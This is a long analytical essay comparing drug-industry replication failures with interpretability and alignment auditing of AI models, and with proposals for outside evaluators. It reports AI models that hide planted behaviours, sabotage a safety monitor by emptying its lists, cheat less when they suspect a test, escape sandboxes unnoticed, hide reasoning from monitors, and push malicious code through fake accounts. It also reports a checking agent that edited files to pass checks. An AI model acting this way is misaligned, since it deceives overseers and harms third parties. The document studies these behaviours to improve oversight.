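Using several models does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, each test passes the top tenth of candidates. Finding one candidate that works takes 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9. It takes 70 with three tests in a row that have correlations of 0.6, and those tests still pass a larger share of failures. Adding a second test can make the choices worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients. Amgen's practice of trying a finding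 in additional models therefore helped only to the extent that those models failed in different ways.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average model has become worse over time. Once a model that predicts well has led to good treatments, researchers need it less. The models still in use are for diseases that nobody can yet treat, often because the models are poor. In their simulation, models with low predictive validity also tended to be less reliable, so the same process could plausibly have contributed to failed replications, though a simulation can't show that it did.

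The trend in the industry's output is at least compatible with their view. Scannell says that from 1950 to 2010 the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending roughly halved every nine years, even as laboratory techniques became far faster and cheaper. Since 2010 that number has been about flat. Rising standards also contributed to the decline, because a new drug has to improve on all the old ones and satisfy stricter regulators.

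A company with a large stake in usable results should want better models, and Scannell knows of some companies that take the problem very seriously. But competitors share the benefit of a better model, as they do with a published replication. Scientists working on cancer drugs told Scannell that they knew their models were poor. If they paid for a better one and it led them to a good target, they would have to reveal the target when they published early trial results. Competitors could then develop their own drugs against it without having paid for the model.

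## Interpretability put to the test inside AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Interpretability researchers, like drug companies, can easily measure things that have little to do with usefulness. They can score a sparse autoencoder by how accurately its features reproduce a network's activity, or by how well people can label the features, without learning whether it helps anyone check a model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic set harder tests, checking whether the tools could find something the researchers already knew was there and comparing them with simpler methods.

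### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's attempt to find out whether the investment was worthwhile. The team could not check the autoencoders' features directly, because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model. It reasoned that a tool that would one day detect deception should already do some practical job about as well as existing methods. It chose to test the autoencoders on detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful.

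The existing method was a linear probe. To build one, researchers record a network's internal activity on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then find the weighted sum of that activity that best separates the two groups. The team compared this with probes that could use only one or a few of an autoencoder's features. It expected the restriction to help with unfamiliar prompts, because an ordinary probe might rely on an incidental detail of the training examples, such as their punctuation, whereas a feature for violence or danger should mean the same thing in any prompt.

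The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, using the activity of Gemma 2, a small Google model, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained new kinds of jailbreak, wording meant to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. Others, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters, only looked harmful.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A single autoencoder feature could not properly separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about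 half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the activity itself. The team could not tell how much of the remaining gap arose because the autoencoder captured the relevant concepts imprecisely, and how much because "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few simple concepts. Both methods use the model's internal activity, so the result is evidence against sparse autoencoders but not against using internal activity in general. The team thought linear probes could already monitor advanced models with little computation.

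Other researchers had similar disappointments. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. They wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong method to compare against. A new tool can therefore appear to work only because it was compared with a weak method.

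After these results, Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues suspected that the whole field had over-invested in them. They distinguished the ambitious goal of finding the true units of a network's computation from the more pragmatic goal of building imperfect tools that help with a particular problem. The team planned to compare versions of a model, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

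The best argument for keeping sparse autoencoders is that they may reveal things nobody was looking for. Training a linear probe requires labelled examples of its target, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so they can suggest what to investigate.

In the DeepMind project, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed such differences before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar dataset flaws without using an autoencoder, by reading the texts that a linear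 probe responded to most strongly.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Smith and colleagues were most hopeful about using autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour, and cited an experiment at Anthropic. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues there trained a model to pursue an objective without revealing it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means giving answers that the scoring system used in training would rate highly, whether or not they help the user. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

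*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The game therefore suggests that extra access helps, but it can't show whether the internals or the training data made the difference. The paper also cites a later game in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

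People who have played such a game know the answer and can't play again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to replace the auditors, and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early idea, but when Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

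Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning were key to winning. In one demonstration, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that its target recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did. Defenders of sparse autoencoders have this kind of use in mind. The internal tool only has to supply a good guess, because the auditor can test it by ordinary means.

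The evidence is still limited. It covers one planted objective, and Anthropic scored the agents on the same game it had used to develop them, which may have made them look better than they were. Searching the training data also requires access to it, which an outside auditor may not have. Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model, so other researchers can run the game themselves.

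### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026, extends the idea to 56 models. The team, many of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

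They taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which made the models much better at hiding the behaviour. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations.

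The most useful addition raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. This sometimes revealed what the target had learned to hide. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without a second model to write the inputs, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

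Five tools did look inside:

- **Sparse autoencoders**, which listed the features active while the model answered general questions.
- **Activation oracles**, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.
- **The logit lens**, which shows what words the network would produce if its computation stopped partway.
- **Two kinds of steering**, which add a pattern to the model's activity to push it towards honesty or confession.

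The table shows how much these tools together changed the success rate.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average change across the four groups was less than half a percentage point. One tool, steering towards honesty, lowered the average. It cut the success rate to 22.3% because models reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. The other four tools averaged about three percentage points better than chat. The benchmark covers only 14 behaviours, so a gain this small might not appear for others.

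Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit in any of the four groups, but they helped a lot with one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. This supports the argument that autoencoders can suggest where to look. But on the same model, activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the tools that did not use the model's internals each succeeded in 15.

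In another case, the agent missed evidence that its tools had provided. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right output only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not identify the cheating. An auditor more skilled at interpreting internal clues might have got more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that improving agents may narrow this gap between the evidence available and the agent's use of it.

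The last two rows of the table are more worrying, because auditors most need help with models that conceal things well. With those models, internal tools made the agent slightly worse. No tool helped much with the hardest group, the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best tool improved on chat by only 2.1 points.

It is unclear how far this applies to the models that companies release. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces in a model's activity. A fault that developed gradually in ordinary training could be harder to find. The researchers had also refined the tools on 12 of the models with weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why the tools did better on such models.

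### Audits before release and the evidence in system cards

These games did not test the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of that audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

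Bowman classified all five correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of deceptive phrases, so the monitor could no longer detect anything. However, the automated agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent usually noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of them.

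The audit succeeded by studying behaviour and did not need interpretability. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal anything, and some wrote openly about their hidden goal in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues suggested next trying models that hide their aims, or that recognise a test and behave well during it. Internal evidence should matter most for such models, because their behaviour would reveal less.

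Anthropic already includes evidence from a model's internals in its system cards, which describe a new model and the company's tests of it. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, uses this evidence to estimate how often the model treats an audit as a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

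Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of its audit conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An auditor who read only the conversations could miss some of these cases, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

But cheema points out that the card barely estimates how, or how much, this awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. If it makes Mythos 5.2 behave better, the audit makes the model look safer than it is. If it mostly affects harmless choices, the 43% matters much less. Readers therefore can't tell how far to lower their confidence in the rest of the audit.

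The readouts could also be mislabelled, for instance if a supposed test-awareness feature responds to any artificial-sounding text. Anthropic could check the score by running the same procedure on models in which it had planted or removed test awareness, much as AuditBench does with other behaviours.

In the published cards, release does not depend on a fixed score on such measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but that its judgements about risk categories are still "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz still thinks the process usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. Internal evidence is one of many inputs to this judgement, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight it had.

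### Models that suspect a test

A small outside experiment suggests that the awareness does change behaviour. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

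The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because it had produced the most telling change in earlier work, so peralice calls the result very tentative. But a difference that large would be a serious problem for auditors. If they observed only the 7% rate, they would underestimate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of almost five.

A similar uncertainty affects a real incident in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer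 to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters because an improvement that depends on recognising a test may disappear in actual use.

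Interpretability could help settle the question. Researchers could suppress the internal activity that seems to represent being tested and see whether the newer models then misbehave more often. They would also need to make changes of the same size to unrelated activity, since any disturbance might make a model behave badly. If only the first change increased misbehaviour, that would be good evidence that the newer models had been behaving better because they were aware of being tested.

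The need for such evidence is growing because other forms of oversight are getting weaker. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to assess how such monitoring might become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

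凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot check steps the model never writes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words.

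AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

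In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic's 43% counts only cases where awareness of being evaluated seemed to shape a choice, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

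AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still considers monitoring useful, and concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace reasoning that people can read. The AuditBench results support this caution. Internal tools helped least with the models that had learned to conceal the most, though nobody has shown that the same would hold for a frontier model with a stronger auditor.

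### Checking the interpretability research itself

An auditor who uses an interpretability method also depends on the research behind it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads an interpretability study, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. They tried it on 30 pieces of research. People had written ten of these, and AI agents had produced the other 20, of which ten repeated published work and ten addressed open questions.

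The agent found at least one reproducibility failure in 28 of the 30, and a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results did not support, in 24. Many of the reproducibility failures were mundane, such as missing software packages, models that would not load, or code that expected data in a different shape. In a more serious example, code meant to check whether an answer was valid only checked whether it appeared in a list.

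The 93.3% figure measures reproducibility in the narrow sense, so it does not mean that nearly all interpretability findings are false. A study counted toward it if it failed even one of 11 items. The agent also examined each study three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. If the agent wrongly failed an item in 3% of its checks, and these errors were independent, about 63% of flawless studies would still fail at least one item. Only three of the 30 studies failed any of the tests on new data or models. Because AI agents produced two-thirds of the sample, the overall figure is a poor guide to the published literature.

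The agent agreed with human experts in more than 80% of its judgements. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had identified, and 51 more that they had missed. When it was not allowed to run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average, so careful reading could not replace running the code. However, the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each study. Independent reviewers might have agreed with the agent less.

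Code can also run without errors and produce a meaningless result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

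Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and recorded its activity on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activity were significantly correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different activity, so a probe can pick up information that was already in the text. Other researchers have found features that look interpretable by applying sparse autoencoders to random networks.

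Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to a network with the same design but random weights, and trusting only results that clearly differ from those on the random network. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They consider the check a very low bar. A method may pass it and still give one of several incompatible explanations that fit the data equally well, so they also want researchers to test specific rival explanations and state how uncertain their own is.

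How much this matters depends on how the result is used. The Google DeepMind probe detects harmful prompts well, and a company could use it as a filter even if a random network did the same job. To show that the model itself represents harmful intent, researchers need to make the comparison with a random network. Showing that the model uses this information when it answers takes a further experiment that changes the model's activity. An audit for hidden aims depends on claims about what information the model uses.

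Researchers may also reach conflicting explanations by reasonable methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how a network produced the same behaviour. Someone relying on either paper would have had no warning that its explanation was only partly right. A third paper later showed that this was true of both, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare directly.

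Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, instead of leaving them scattered across forums and private messages. The community would use what it learned there to develop guidelines, such as testing a method on random networks and reporting where it fails. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so when one failed, readers could see which claims it put in doubt.

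The proposal has not been tried, and Lan and colleagues accept that the platform would be of little use unless many people took part. Amgen's channel for replications had the same problem. Interpretability has an advantage, since outsiders can repeat much of the work with public models and few resources. But they can't repeat the internal readouts in the Mythos 5.2 system card unless Anthropic gives them access to the model.

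## Where the comparison between drug companies and AI companies holds and where it fails

The drug companies' experience can support either a hopeful or a pessimistic forecast for interpretability. The hopeful argument goes like this:

- Drug companies were about to spend a lot of money on academic findings, so they checked them and caught many that they could not use.
- AI companies plan to rely on interpretability when they audit their models, so they need it to work.
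- AI companies will therefore find interpretability's errors and correct them.

The pessimistic argument starts from the same history:

- Most landmark claims about cancer failed when Amgen tested them.
- Interpretability is a young field that also rewards striking claims and has few agreed standards.
- Most of its landmark claims will therefore fail too.

Bayer and Amgen found errors but kept the details private, so other researchers could not correct them. The drug record therefore suggests, at most, that AI companies will learn which interpretability methods don't work for them. Even that assumes they need audits that find problems, but a company may mainly want an audit that persuades other people its model is safe.

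The pessimistic argument has weak premises as well. Some of the 47 findings Amgen failed to replicate may have been real effects that were too narrow to use. Cancer biology was an established field in 2012, although the claims Amgen tested were new. Auditors also don't need most published claims to be true. If nine methods out of ten fail but a good test identifies the one that works, they can use that one.

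### Buyers and sellers

An AI company is in a buyer's position when it decides whether to rely on a method, but in a seller's position when it judges its own model before release.

| What the company does | Closest role in the drug industry | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind compares sparse autoencoders with linear probes | Buyer validating a target | It stops spending on a weak method |
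| Anthropic tries auditing tools on models with planted behaviours | Buyer testing an assay on compounds with known effects | It improves or drops the tool |
| Anthropic audits its own model before release | Seller running a trial of its own drug | It may have to delay the release |
| Anthropic reports the audit in a system card | Seller publishing the trial | Customers may lose confidence |

A buyer gains from an honest negative result, as Amgen did when it avoided a useless drug programme. Google DeepMind's team even published evidence against a tool in which it had invested heavily. But once a buyer has committed to a finding or tool, it can have a seller's incentive to defend it. After GSK bought Sirtris, it had a reason to defend the science behind the purchase. A company that has built its audits around one interpretability tool has a similar reason not to look for the tool's faults.

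A company auditing its own model can make the wrong decision even if it is honest and the tool works. Suppose a delay would cost the company $1 billion and give it time to fix any hidden problem. Releasing a model with such a problem would cost the company $10 billion and society, including the company, $100 billion. Considering only its own costs, the company should delay if the chance of a problem is above 10%. Leaving aside what users lose by waiting, the public would want a delay if the chance is above 1%. The company also has little reason to pay for an audit precise enough to tell a 2% risk from an 8% risk, because it would release the model in either case. A drug company choosing a target has less of this conflict because it bears most of the cost of believing a false finding.

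Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks other incentives can push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives AI companies a reason to publish safety work, whereas drug companies had no such reason to publish their failed replications. But job candidates can see that a company audits its models much more easily than they can see how many problems the audit misses. Companies may therefore attract recruits by doing audits, whether or not the audits are any good.

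Amodei accepts that commercial competition also creates the opposite incentive. Companies testing tools have reason to correct errors without much outside help, but the release decision needs a judge who does not lose money when the result is unfavourable.

### What happens when the check is wrong

A drug that does nothing usually fails visibly in Phase II trials, but an audit that misses a hidden problem looks the same as an audit of a sound model, because the auditors find nothing in either case.

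Suppose a company audits 40 models and finds a serious hidden problem in two. Perhaps 5% of its models had such a problem and the audit caught them all, or perhaps 10% did and the audit caught half. The company's records would look the same in both cases, and it could not find out which was true by auditing more models in the same way.

A clean audit may also be less reassuring than it seems. The best tool in AuditBench found the planted behaviour 58% of the time. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden problem, a clean result from an audit with that detection rate lowers the chance only to about 4.5%, even if the audit never raises a false alarm.

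Some problems that testing misses come to light later. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers could not have caught the behaviour by their usual method of examining the final version of a model, because it arose much earlier in development. Such incidents reveal only behaviour that somebody outside the company notices. A model that slightly biased its advice might never cause an incident that anyone could trace to it.

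Drug companies have a similar blind spot. Bayer, for example, never learned whether the targets it abandoned would have worked. But abandoning a target may keep a medicine from patients, while an audit that misses a problem lets a faulty model into use.

### Whether planted problems can replace natural ones

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an auditor should find, so they can count the auditor's misses. This test is the best substitute AI companies have for a clinical trial, and it is much better than judging a tool by how plausible its explanations sound. Like a mouse model, though, it is useful only if success on planted behaviours predicts success on behaviours that nobody planted.

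In AuditBench, tools for examining a model's internals helped the auditing agent with some models and slightly hindered it with others, depending on how the researchers had planted the same 14 behaviours and trained the models to hide them. If the tools' benefit depends on such details, it could easily change again for a behaviour that developed by accident.

AI companies could check planted behaviours against natural ones more directly than drug companies can check mice against patients. A company can keep a copy of every model, so when somebody discovers a natural problem, it can give the old copy to auditors who don't know what went wrong. After enough cases, it could see whether the tools that did best on planted behaviours also did best on natural ones. With ten tools, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The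 natural cases would still be a biased sample, because they would include only problems that somebody had found.

Outside evaluators have started work that could supply such cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Both projects study problems that arose in ordinary training, so their results could show what tests on planted behaviours miss.

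### Faster checks, but on fewer models

Checking interpretability research is far quicker than checking a drug target. A validation project at Bayer took 6 to 12 months on average. The experts who checked 30 pieces of interpretability research for Bai and colleagues needed an average of 2.2 hours each, and the AI agent took about an hour even for the studies that people had written. The comparison is a little unfair because Bayer's scientists also built new tests, but the difference is still very large.

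Interpretability researchers can also give each other exact copies of what they study, whereas two cancer laboratories may unknowingly use different cells.

Exact copies don't solve the problem of incomplete records. Bai and colleagues found that one published method for making a language model forget a concept came without the code for two of its reported experiments. In another study, an AI research agent calculated a result from only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. Using all the data raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.72 and didn't change the conclusion, but the report had described the work inaccurately.

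AI agents could do many more checks than people have time for, but they also introduce errors. In early runs, the agent built by Bai and colleagues sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated these edits, and the team also restricted the agent's access to files. Copies of one agent may also miss the same errors, so agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent laboratories.

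Checks also depend on someone wanting them done. Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers face deadlines to publish new papers and get little prestige for verifying small parts of old ones. Academic biologists had the same problem. It is easier to overcome in interpretability, because one interested student can check a paper in an afternoon, but it still exists.

The advantages are greatest for research on public models, but audits before release involve models whose weights companies keep secret. Pfizer could make Sirtris's compounds in its own laboratory and publish what it found, but a rival can't do the same with Anthropic's unreleased model. Few companies build such models, so there are also fewer potential critics than in the drug industry. Recent AI models also sometimes behave differently when a situation looks like a test, a problem that drug researchers don't have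 with mice. Cheap replication may therefore improve published research quickly, while audits of the most capable models remain hard to check.

### Why a replication rate from biomedicine is not a forecast

Amgen's 11% replication rate depended on how it chose the papers, how likely the original hypotheses were to be true, how large the experiments were and what Amgen counted as success. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for interpretability, so the 11% can't be used to estimate how often interpretability findings would replicate.

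The typical errors may also differ. Chance produces many false results in small mouse experiments. An interpretability researcher can often run thousands of prompts at little extra cost, which removes much of the error due to chance but doesn't correct a wrong explanation.

Researchers often look for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour by copying activity from one run of the network into another and seeing how much of the behaviour returns. They can measure the change in the network's raw scores or in the probabilities calculated from them. Lan and colleagues warn that this choice can change which parts appear most important. Two teams that made different choices could each repeat their own result every time and still disagree about how the network works. In such a field, 95% of results could replicate even if many of the explanations were mistaken.

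To the objection that explanations matter little if a method works in practice, Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define "works", and that a benchmark may leave out situations that arise in deployment. Their reply is right for audits, where failures are hard to see. But a company can measure more directly whether a filter blocks harmful prompts, and may not need to know why it works.

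The choice of biomedicine also biases the forecast. Preclinical cancer research is well known because so many of its findings failed to replicate, so a forecaster who picks it for that reason has partly assumed the answer. Suppose 20 fields have replication rates spread evenly from 30% to 90%, and only the five worst become famous. A forecaster who relies on famous cases will expect a rate of about 36%, although the average across all 20 fields is 60%.

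The bias could be smaller than this, because untested fields may be just as unreliable. The Brazilian project did not select famous papers and still found a low success rate, but it only covered biomedicine, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. A forecast would be fairer if forecasters chose comparison fields by features such as the cost of an experiment and the ease of sharing materials, before looking at replication rates. The biomedical cases would then be more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

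### Outside evaluators and the example of drug regulation

Drug companies also judge their own products, so the law gives the FDA the final decision. In late 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed several versions of an outside judge for AI.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises what Amodei wants from legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block training as well as release. Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly an employee's access. The other two principles would slow progress, partly by preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one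 careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well.

Three bills in the US Congress contain similar ideas. None had become law by early December. The table compares the bills, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with drug regulation.

| | Who does the testing | What the government can require |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for new drugs | The company, with the FDA reviewing its plans and results | Evidence of safety and efficacy before any sale |
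| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards; it can also block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but it can block dangerous models |

Who has the burden of proof is especially important when audits often find nothing. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, a missed problem leads to release. The FDA instead requires the company to show that its drug works, and the MONITOR Act comes closest to this by requiring approval. Drug companies can meet the FDA's requirement with clinical trials, but nobody has an equally good test for hidden aims in an AI model. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might therefore have to block every model or accept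 weak evidence.

Drug regulators can focus on the point of sale more easily than AI regulators can, because a drug does little harm in a company's storeroom. Apollo Research points out that an AI model could cause serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before both internal use and release, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The White House has set a much earlier deadline, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

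Evaluators hired by the company they evaluate may be reluctant to upset it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better and that neither is available yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence as a requirement, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than a regulator would. Drug companies also pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, but they can't switch to a different regulator.

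Access matters as well as money. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The programme announced in November was narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four outside organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

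Apollo Research, one of the four, has better publication terms than those Amgen accepted from the scientists whose work it checked. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Amgen's 2012 paper did not mention its confidentiality agreements, so readers could not judge what it had left out.

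Companies also have a stake in the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated privately was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. The principles Amodei published a month later are stricter, since they would let the government block models. They deserve to be judged on their content, but the leaked draft gives legislators good reason to compare any bill with its sponsors' public statements.

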